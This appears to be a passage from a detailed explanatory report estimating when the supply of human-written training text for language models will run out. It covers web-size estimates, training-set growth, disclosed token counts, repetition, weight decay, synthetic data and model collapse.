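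Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of people using it. Figures for the large platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that down for earlier years, when fewer people were online, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens (95% interval 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion). The total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web. The interval is narrow partly because it leaves out any change in how much the average user writes. A cross-check for closed platforms, which divides one platform's text by its share of web traffic, gives estimates from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook.

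Private messages would add more than a quadrillion tokens. That estimate is too low by about a third, because the paper counts an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, when its own rate of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much non-public text, because of privacy law and because competing companies hold it. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

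### Quality and repetition

Much of the web is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without losing much performance. They base this on results such as an experiment in which a model did best when researchers kept only about 10% of the raw crawl. Another team filtered the web into a set of 5 trillion tokens that outperformed hand-picked collections.

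Developers can also train on the same text several times. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that repetition can help as much as having 3 to 15 times as much text, though each pass helps less than the one before. Reaching the upper end would take an impractical number of passes, so the 2024 estimate uses a factor of 3 to 5.

Multiplying the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens by the middle values of both ranges, 20% and 3.9, gives about 400 trillion. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, summarises the result as about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion figure measures training value and counts each token about four times, so it represents only about 75 trillion different tokens.

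Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How fast training sets were growing

Training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0) across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Growth from GPT-3 to Llama 3 was similar, at a factor of 2.7 a year. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens in 2020, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), and Llama 3 used 15 trillion in 2024.

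Villalobos and colleagues also projected demand from training compute. Compute C equals 6ND, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has N = D/20, so

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the size projected for 2028, would use about 410 trillion tokens. This compute-based projection matches the historical trend until around 2030, then slows as power, chips and money limit compute. The forecast gives equal weight to this projection and one that extends the historical trend. Its median estimate is that a training set will be as large as the whole stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

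### Working out the date by hand

If demand grows by a constant factor, the time left is

years = ln(stock / current training set) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one-twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. At the paper's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, training sets would reach the size of the full stock in ln 20 / ln 2.4, or 3.4 years, in September 2027. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, as the paper does, adds about half a year. If the web grew by 5% a year, that would add only two months.

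The next table repeats the calculation with other stocks and growth rates.

| Yearly growth of training sets | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 times | Early 2026 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 2.4 times | Mid-2026 | September 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 1.9 times | Spring 2027 | End of 2028 | Late 2030 |
| 1.5 times | End of 2028 | Autumn 2031 | 2034 |
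| 1.25 times | 2032 | 2037 | 2043 |

At the paper's growth rate for demand, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date it runs out by only 2.6 years. If demand grows 1.5 times a year instead, the same error moves the date by almost six years. Slower growth also delays the date for a stock of 300 trillion tokens, by four years at 1.5 times a year and by ten years at 1.25 times.

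### Why the forecast moved

The 2022 version forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, according to Epoch AI. Fortune (2024) reported the forecast as 2026, the date by which the 2022 version rated exhaustion as likely. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, on the assumption that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

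Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that models can reuse text with little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. If the amount of text used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, increasing the supply from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens delays the date it runs out by 3.9 years, about the difference between 2024 and 2028.

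Most of the revision therefore came from learning how to use text that already existed. The estimate could rise again if filtering improves, or fall if developers raise their standards. Because the size of the stock depends on what counts as useful text, the forecast should have wider error bars than its formal interval.

### Overtraining

The 2028 date assumes the optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers overtrain a model when they exceed that ratio to make it cheaper to run. A model overtrained fivefold uses 100 tokens per parameter. With the same training compute, it is trained on √5, or 2.24, times as much text as a model at the optimal ratio and has 45% as many parameters, so each answer costs less than half as much to produce.

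Training a smaller model on more tokens with the same compute raises the loss very little. Under the refitted scaling law, the loss is 0.078 above the floor for a model with 510 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and 0.082 above the floor for a model with 228 billion parameters trained on 20.8 trillion tokens.

If developers need 2.24 times as much text, they run out about a year earlier at the paper's growth rate, in 2027 instead of 2028. Overtraining 100-fold multiplies the need for text by 10 and moves the date to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues modelled how much overtraining would earn a developer the most, and the answer ranged from almost none to 100-fold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality.

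They considered fivefold overtraining reasonable for the largest models. Small models are overtrained much more. Token counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) add up to 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, which means it was overtrained more than 180-fold. But a small model's training set brings the limit closer only if it is larger than those of frontier models.

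### Training sets disclosed since 2024

Developers' published token counts are a direct test of the growth forecast. The last column of the table starts from Llama 3's count and multiplies it by 2.4 each year.

| Model | Date | Tokens disclosed (trillions) | Tokens projected (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 27 |
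| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | About 100 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | About 110 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 | About 110 |

Most of the figures through 2024 come from *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), and the later ones come from developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

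The largest disclosed training sets kept up with the projection for a year. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that Qwen2.5-Coder's total of about 23 trillion tokens was probably the most anyone had disclosed. Within five months Alibaba and Meta had reported 36 trillion and about 40 trillion. Then the disclosed maximum stopped rising. DeepSeek more than doubled its training set in a year and a half, to 33 trillion tokens, but that was only a third of the projection and less than Alibaba had used a year earlier. Alibaba may have used more since then. The Decoder reports its claim, without a figure, that Qwen3.5 had considerably more training data than its predecessor.

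The small sets at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about the frontier, because their developers were not competing to build the largest model. The counts also aren't fully comparable. *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Llama 4's total includes images and video, and Qwen3's includes text generated by earlier Qwen models. So the amount of human text in the largest sets has probably grown even less than the totals in the table.

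From April 2024 to mid-2026, the largest disclosed token total grew by about 1.6 times a year, compared with the paper's rate of 2.4. If the total grows from 40 trillion tokens in mid-2026, a stock of 300 trillion lasts until late 2028 at the paper's rate and until mid-2031 at 1.5 times a year. Both dates fall within the paper's original interval, but the later one now looks more likely for developers who publish their token counts.

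OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose how much text they train on. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that these companies can decide for themselves what to reveal about their training data. Their compute allows only a rough estimate. If Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ operations for Claude Mythos is right, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies 58 trillion training tokens, and five times that ratio implies 130 trillion.

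The ratio of tokens to parameters could also be much higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them per token, which reduces the compute each token needs. It trained on about 670 tokens for every parameter in use. At that ratio, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would use 335 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock. Anthropic is unlikely to have used that much text, but outsiders can't tell from compute alone whether the leading companies are near the limit.

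### Claims that the text is already used up

Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that AI had reached "peak data". He compared data to fossil fuel, since there is only one internet. Data Stewards reports that the AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, describes similar worries and mentions projections that data will run out between 2026 and 2032. Those years match Villalobos and colleagues' forecast, so the AI Index's range probably comes from that forecast and isn't a second estimate.

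Running out of text is only partly like running out of oil. Burning oil destroys it, but any number of developers can train on the same page, and each can reuse it, though less efficiently. Oil production falls after its peak, whereas after "peak data" a developer could still train on everything it had before but could no longer make the next training set much larger.

Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, made a stronger claim at a forum in Guangzhou on 16 September 2026. 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026) reports her saying that scaling laws still hold, and that people talk about them less because the internet data open to crawlers is gone. She was arguing for merging thousands of specialist models trained on local data, and she runs an AI company, so she had a reason to stress the limits of the usual approach. The next table suggests she may still be roughly right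 about the text that is easiest to get.

| Text | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Indexed web, after removing low-quality text | 51–204 |
| Common Crawl | 130 |
| Common Crawl, after removing low-quality text | 13–52 |

The usable part of Common Crawl is about as large as the biggest disclosed training sets. A developer who relies on it may therefore have used nearly all of its useful text already, even though the indexed web holds perhaps four times as much. Reaching the rest takes a better crawler, access to sites that Common Crawl misses, and more filtering. It can therefore be fair to say that the data has run out, if that means text that is easy to download, and also that there is enough until 2028, if that includes everything a determined company could collect and reuse.

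### Books, licences and blocked crawlers

Books are among the best training text, but the supply is limited. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library that contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 each. In 2010 Google counted roughly 130 million different books in the world. At the Harvard volumes' average length, they would total 32 trillion tokens, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set.

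Most of those books are under copyright. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes how US litigation has separated training from acquisition, so training on a work may be fair use, but acquiring the copy unlawfully is still infringement. A developer with money can buy and scan books or license archives. *Facts Fade Fast* notes that GPT-4o's training data included paywalled content and archives from OpenAI's partners. The richest companies therefore have access to more text.

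Text that anyone may reuse is far scarcer. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, which is about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Llama 3 was trained on more than seven times as much.

Website owners have also begun to block crawlers, usually with robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site's pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found a sharp rise in such blocking in mid-2023. Within a year, new restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a popular training set made from Common Crawl, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text. Since July 2025 the network company Cloudflare, which serves about a fifth of all websites, has blocked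 AI crawlers by default on new sites.

Even the largest of these losses, 45% of the stock, would bring exhaustion forward by only eight months if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or by a year and a half if they grow 1.5-fold. The effect on quality could be worse, because the owners of the most valuable sites are the most likely to block crawlers. In practice developers lose less than the counts imply, since robots.txt is only a request and they keep pages they downloaded earlier. They mainly lose new text, such as recent news.

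### AI-written pages

AI now writes much of the new text on the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or between a tenth and a quarter of the amount they estimate people upload. Most of that generated text stays in private conversations, however. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an automatic detector on a sample of English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated that AI was writing about half of the new ones. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the exact share is uncertain.

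AI-written web pages don't reduce the amount of older human text, and they barely affect when it runs out. If half of all new pages are AI-written, human text on the web grows by perhaps 0–5% a year instead of 0–10%, a tiny difference compared with any plausible growth in training sets. But new crawls take more work to clean. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on other models' output.

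Pages that no person wrote also make the stock of human text harder to measure. Google's result counts include them, so repeating the 2024 estimate's method today would overstate the supply. No newer full estimate seems to have appeared.

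## Calculating what a text shortage costs

Suppose developers have used all the suitable human text they can get, while their compute keeps growing fourfold a year. They can still build larger models, and the 2022 scaling law gives a first estimate of how much that would help. The calculation fixes D at 75 trillion tokens, the number of different tokens in the estimated stock, and lets only N grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model with 3.75 trillion parameters, which takes 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations to train. With the refitted constants, its loss is

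1.817 + 482.0/(3.75 × 10¹²)^0.348 + 2,085.4/(7.5 × 10¹³)^0.366 = 1.817 + 0.0203 + 0.0174

A larger model reduces only the 0.0203. The table compares this developer, whose text is fixed, with one whose supply of text grows along with its models. The last column gives the extra time the developer with fixed text needs to reach the same loss.

| Compute | Time at fourfold growth | Parameters, text fixed | Loss above 1.817, text fixed | Loss above 1.817, text growing | Delay |
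|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10²⁷ | – | 3.75 trillion | 0.0377 | 0.0377 | None |
| 10 times as much | 1.7 years | 37.5 trillion | 0.0265 | 0.0250 | 3 months |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 375 trillion | 0.0215 | 0.0166 | 1 year |
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 3,750 trillion | 0.0192 | 0.0110 | 2.3 years |
| No limit | – | No limit | 0.0174 | 0 | – |

With fixed text, adding compute lowers the loss towards a floor of about 1.834. The shortage has little effect at first, since ten times as much compute lowers the loss as much as seven times would with unlimited text. A hundredfold increase is equivalent to only a 23-fold increase with unlimited text, and no increase can match a 76-fold one. A developer with unlimited text would reach a loss of 1.834 in just over three years.

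These figures extrapolate far beyond the training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula. Even the first row of the table assumes a model more than 200 times as large as the largest in those runs, and 150 times as much text as any of them used.

The formula also assumes that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. Having less text raised the loss more in larger models. They then fitted a new formula that links the two terms but has no more constants than the old one. When they used the three smaller amounts of text to predict results for the largest, the new formula's typical error was 0.006 and the old formula's was 0.031.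 The table may therefore understate how much a shortage would raise the loss of the largest models.

### Training on the same text again

The table assumes that a model sees each token once, but developers can also train a model on the same text several times. Researchers call each pass an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. The models had between 10 million and 8.7 billion parameters and processed up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion. In a separate test with 4.2-billion-parameter models, training for up to about four passes made no significant difference to scores on 19 language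 tasks.

Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each further pass loses a fixed fraction of the value of the one before. They express the total in effective tokens, the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* determines how fast repetition loses its value. Their fit gave R* = 15.4. The results for 75 trillion tokens are:

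| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 100% |
| 2 | 150 | 148 | 97% |
| 4 | 300 | 279 | 85% |
| 16 | 1,200 | 794 | 39% |
| 64 | 4,800 | 1,211 | 2% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,230 | 0% |

The estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from training on the same text about four times, so a forecaster who adds that gain to the stock counts it twice. Going from four passes to 16 would nearly triple the effective text but also quadruple the compute needed to train a model of a given size.

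### When repetition does harm

In the 2023 formula, the predicted loss can level off with extra passes but never rise, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it without most of the runs in which extra passes raised the loss. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat each repeated token as new text but add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

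P · R · N/U

where P is a constant that depends on how developers train the model. Larger models and smaller collections of text both increase the penalty, so at some point a developer should stop adding passes and build a larger model instead. To test this, they trained the models that each formula recommended for 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three. Their model had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the other.

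The 2023 study had advised the opposite, adding passes faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this to constants the study took from another team's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the study's own single-pass results, and refitting them raised this to 99%.

The best number of passes through the text therefore depends on the model's size. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with 2 billion. Showing a model each portion of the text several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole collection before starting again.

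### Learning more from each token

Overfitting depends partly on training technique. Weight decay, a standard setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual level reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The higher setting also made models slightly worse when they saw each token only once, which helps explain why developers with plenty of text had no reason to set it so high.

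In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get if text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard training, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the models worse. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, up to about 30 times its usual value, performance kept improving as models got larger. They also built ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained models, and these did better still.

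The gains are easiest to compare as data efficiency. This is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay was 2.09 times as efficient as the standard recipe, and an ensemble of five such models was 3.75 times as efficient. The study's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The standard recipe already used the best number of passes over the text, so all of these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

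They take a lot of compute, however. With the 16 passes per model that the recipe prescribes, the ensemble of five used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 11,000 times the compute for a single pass over 200 million tokens with a model of the size that the 20-to-one rule recommends. The same multiple for 75 trillion tokens would be about 2 × 10³¹ operations, nearly 100 times the largest training run that Epoch AI expects electric power to allow by 2030. Even with the single model's multiple, the total would be about nine times that limit.

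An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to run for each answer. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by training one 300-million-parameter model on the output of an ensemble of eight models of the same size. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

### Diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict tokens from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, which differ on each pass over a text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) puts R* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for autoregressive ones, and reports that repeated text stayed almost as useful as new text for up to 100 passes. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained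 a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes. It overtook an autoregressive model with matching settings.

Much of this advantage seems to come from comparing diffusion models with badly tuned autoregressive models. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. Strong weight decay reduced these to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's loss, so the autoregressive model's small lead isn't meaningful. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, and likewise finds that autoregressive models can match it with suitable settings. Ni and colleagues could not close the gap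 by adding noise to the autoregressive model's training, but Xu and colleagues closed it with stronger weight decay at every size where they compared the two types of model.

Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on both the original text and a version with some tokens hidden, while keeping weight decay strong. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

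### Would the gains hold at the frontier?

None of these studies used a model close to frontier size. The largest model Muennighoff and colleagues trained had 8.7 billion parameters, and most models in the later studies had fewer than 2 billion. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at four amounts of text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and predict that the gains will persist with more text. But 75 trillion tokens is 47,000 times the largest amount they tested. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their formula holds at the frontier.

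Repetition may help large models less. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repeated text was less useful to the larger ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula implies that repetition can add at most about four times the original text for a 600-million-parameter model. For a 3.75-trillion-parameter model, the limit would be only 11% of the original text, though this applies the formula to a model 6,000 times larger than any they trained.

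Chai and Xiong found instead that model size hardly affected how many passes it took for repeated tokens to fall to half the value of new ones, as long as the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same. They also found that repetition became more useful as that number rose, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite. Chai and Xiong compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on new text, while Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated text from a fitted curve, which can turn small errors in loss into large errors in value. The direct comparison is more convincing, but it covered only models with 23 million to 361 million parameters.

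In Chai and Xiong's formula, the penalty for repeating text depends on the number of passes and the ratio of parameters to text. It therefore doesn't shrink when parameters and text grow in proportion, but the benefit of extra text does. For a 3.75-trillion-parameter model trained on four passes over 75 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 0.007, assuming four bytes per token. Under the 2022 scaling law, four times as much text, all of it new, would lower the loss by about the same amount, so the penalty would cancel the benefit of repetition. However, Chai and Xiong's models had no weight decay. If strong weight decay removed 70% of the penalty, about two-thirds of the benefit would remain.

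This calculation is rough because it combines formulas from different experiments and extends one of them to models 10,000 times larger. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't assume the four-pass rule holds for their largest models, and that whether it does may depend on better training techniques. Testing a model with a few hundred billion parameters would be far more informative than testing another with one billion, but only a rich developer could afford it.

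### Converting efficiency into years

A gain in data efficiency works like a larger stock of text. The number of years of growth that it replaces is

years = ln(efficiency gain) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The answer depends on which growth rate the forecaster uses. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3% a year. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year up to 2024, but the largest disclosed sets have recently grown more slowly, by about 1.5-fold a year.

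| Technique | Efficiency gain | Growth of web text replaced | Delay if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year | Delay if they grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding some tokens | 1.3 times | 9 years | 4 months | 8 months |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09 times | 25 years | 10 months | 1.8 years |
| Strong weight decay, five models | 3.75 times | 45 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
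| The same, extrapolated to the limit | 5.17 times | 56 years | 1.9 years | 4.1 years |

A 3.75-fold efficiency gain therefore replaces 45 years of new writing on the web but delays the shortage by only a year and a half at the faster growth rate. Each technique helps only once, so to keep up with training sets that grow 1.5-fold a year, researchers would have to find another gain as large as the five-model ensemble's every 3.3 years.

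If four passes over the same text turned out to be no better than one for frontier models, the usable stock would be 75 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion, and at the faster rate the shortage would arrive about a year and a half earlier.

### A stop, a slowdown or a higher price?

A text shortage would probably increase the compute needed for progress at first and slow progress later. In the first table, the developer with fixed text initially needs about 40% more compute to reach the same loss as one with unlimited text. Later it needs more than four times as much, and eventually no amount of compute is enough. If better techniques made every token four times as useful, these effects would begin two years later. Progress is unlikely to stop suddenly, because increasing model size would still improve performance when new text runs out.

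The gradual course depends on compute continuing to grow. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls compute "effectively unbounded" because developers can add chips or train for longer. But the hundredfold increase in the table would come close to Epoch AI's power limit for 2030. If compute growth halved, the first tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 1.7, and progress would slow even while text was plentiful.

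The calculation also covers only pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning could keep improving capability after pre-training slowed, although it can get further with a better base model. Pre-training progress would nearly stop only if text and compute both stopped growing and researchers ran out of ways to make models learn more from each token.

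## Judging the substitutes for new human text

A shortage of new human writing matters less if developers can train on something else. To judge a substitute, they need to know whether it contains information the model lacks, how much of it exists, what it costs and which subjects it helps with.

A model's own unedited output cannot replace new human text, because it contains no information the model lacks. Suppose a model gives some next token a probability of 70%, and so produces it 70% of the time when generating text. If the model then trains on that text, each appearance of the token raises the token's score in proportion to 0.3, and each absence lowers it in proportion to 0.7. These changes cancel out on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten, can therefore teach a model something new only if information comes from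 elsewhere, such as a source document, a stronger model or a check that removes wrong answers.

### Rewritten and newly generated text

Developers can have a model restate a human document, perhaps as a clearer article or as questions and answers, or they can give it only a topic and have it write something new. A rewritten page mostly keeps the facts of the original, whereas all the claims in a newly generated page, including any false ones, come from the model.

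*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting pages from Common Crawl and by writing textbook chapters from keywords. The table shows how models with a billion parameters did when trained on each mixture.

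| Training text | Result, compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No clear advantage |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss after a fifth to a tenth of the training |
| Generated textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

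In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. If the gain held for frontier models, it would be like having five to ten times as much text. That would delay the shortage by 1.8 to 2.6 years if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or by 4 to 5.7 years if they grow 1.5-fold a year.

That probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, and rewriting cleans text up, so a developer who already filters carefully would gain less. A high share of synthetic text also hurt the larger models in the study more than the smaller ones.

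*It's All Training* (2026) seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that synthetic text alone has no advantage, but the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human text from many fields. *It's All Training* scored answers to questions, and its 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text beat the same model trained on web text by ten points or more, even after the web-trained model had further training. A model trained on worked answers can easily get better at answering questions without getting better at predicting everything else people write.

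Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a 550-billion-parameter model, gives results by subject. Nvidia continued pre-training partly trained models for 100 billion tokens, with and without the new data.

| Test | Without the new data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA, as multiple choice) | 40.2 | 50.2 |
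| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Programming | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 87.9 |

These are the developer's own figures, and the law and recall tests used a much smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Some of the gains may also come from practice with exam-style questions. Nvidia generated many of the questions from the training portions of public benchmarks, though it says it left out the test questions. GPQA questions have four options, so the first score is only about six points above guessing, and a model could improve a good deal just by learning the format. The legal collection also included some human text, such as federal regulations.

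The recall result is the most interesting of these because the questions came from Wikipedia, which the model had very likely read already. The new data probably added few facts, but it made the model better at retrieving facts it already had. So rewriting can be useful even when it adds little information. It is like training on the same text repeatedly, but with different wording each time. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) goes further by updating the rewriting model during training, so that it concentrates on material the main model hasn't yet learned.

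Translation can provide more training text in languages that are short of it. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into twelve Indian languages. Performance improved substantially when translated and original Indian-language text made up 10% of the training mixture, and larger shares added less.

Large developers already use trillions of tokens of synthetic text. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia describes making 2.1 trillion tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to medium-high-quality web pages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 20-trillion-token mixture prepared for a 400-billion-parameter model included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, reports about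 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pre-training text. Four of its models share a 22-trillion-token collection. These figures, all from the developers, show that a competitive model can learn from a great deal of synthetic text, but not how much worse it would have been without it.

Rewriting text takes relatively little compute because the model doing it can be small. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise finds that the rewriting model needn't always have more than 10 billion parameters, and that the choice of prompt matters most. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations to read 75 trillion tokens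 and write as many. That is about 0.2% of the 10²⁷ operations guessed for Claude Mythos. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training, but even a tenfold loss of efficiency would raise the share only to about 2%.

### Model collapse

In model collapse, each model learns from the previous model's output, and errors build up until the text hardly resembles the original. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to sampling. A model writes a finite amount of text, which leaves out some rare things, so the next model learns that they never happen.

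*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then changes its weighting to match the results. The chance that at least one number is missing from the ten rolls is 73%, and the new die can never roll a missing number. After enough repetitions only one number is left. In general, something with probability q is missing from M independent samples with probability

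(1 − q)^M

If one document in a million mentions a fact and a model writes a million documents, the fact has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation.

Besides sampling, error can come from a model too simple for its data, as when one bell curve has to describe two separate groups, or from training that fails to find the best fit. Rare cases disappear first (early collapse), and later the output loses most of its variety (late collapse).

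Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model-written text, using a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next version on the replacement, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first version continued with church architecture, but the fifth-generation model wrote instead about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. The researchers generated the text with a method that favours the most probable continuations, which would have removed rare text faster than ordinary sampling does. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

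In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The loss rose when the stories each model generated replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data.

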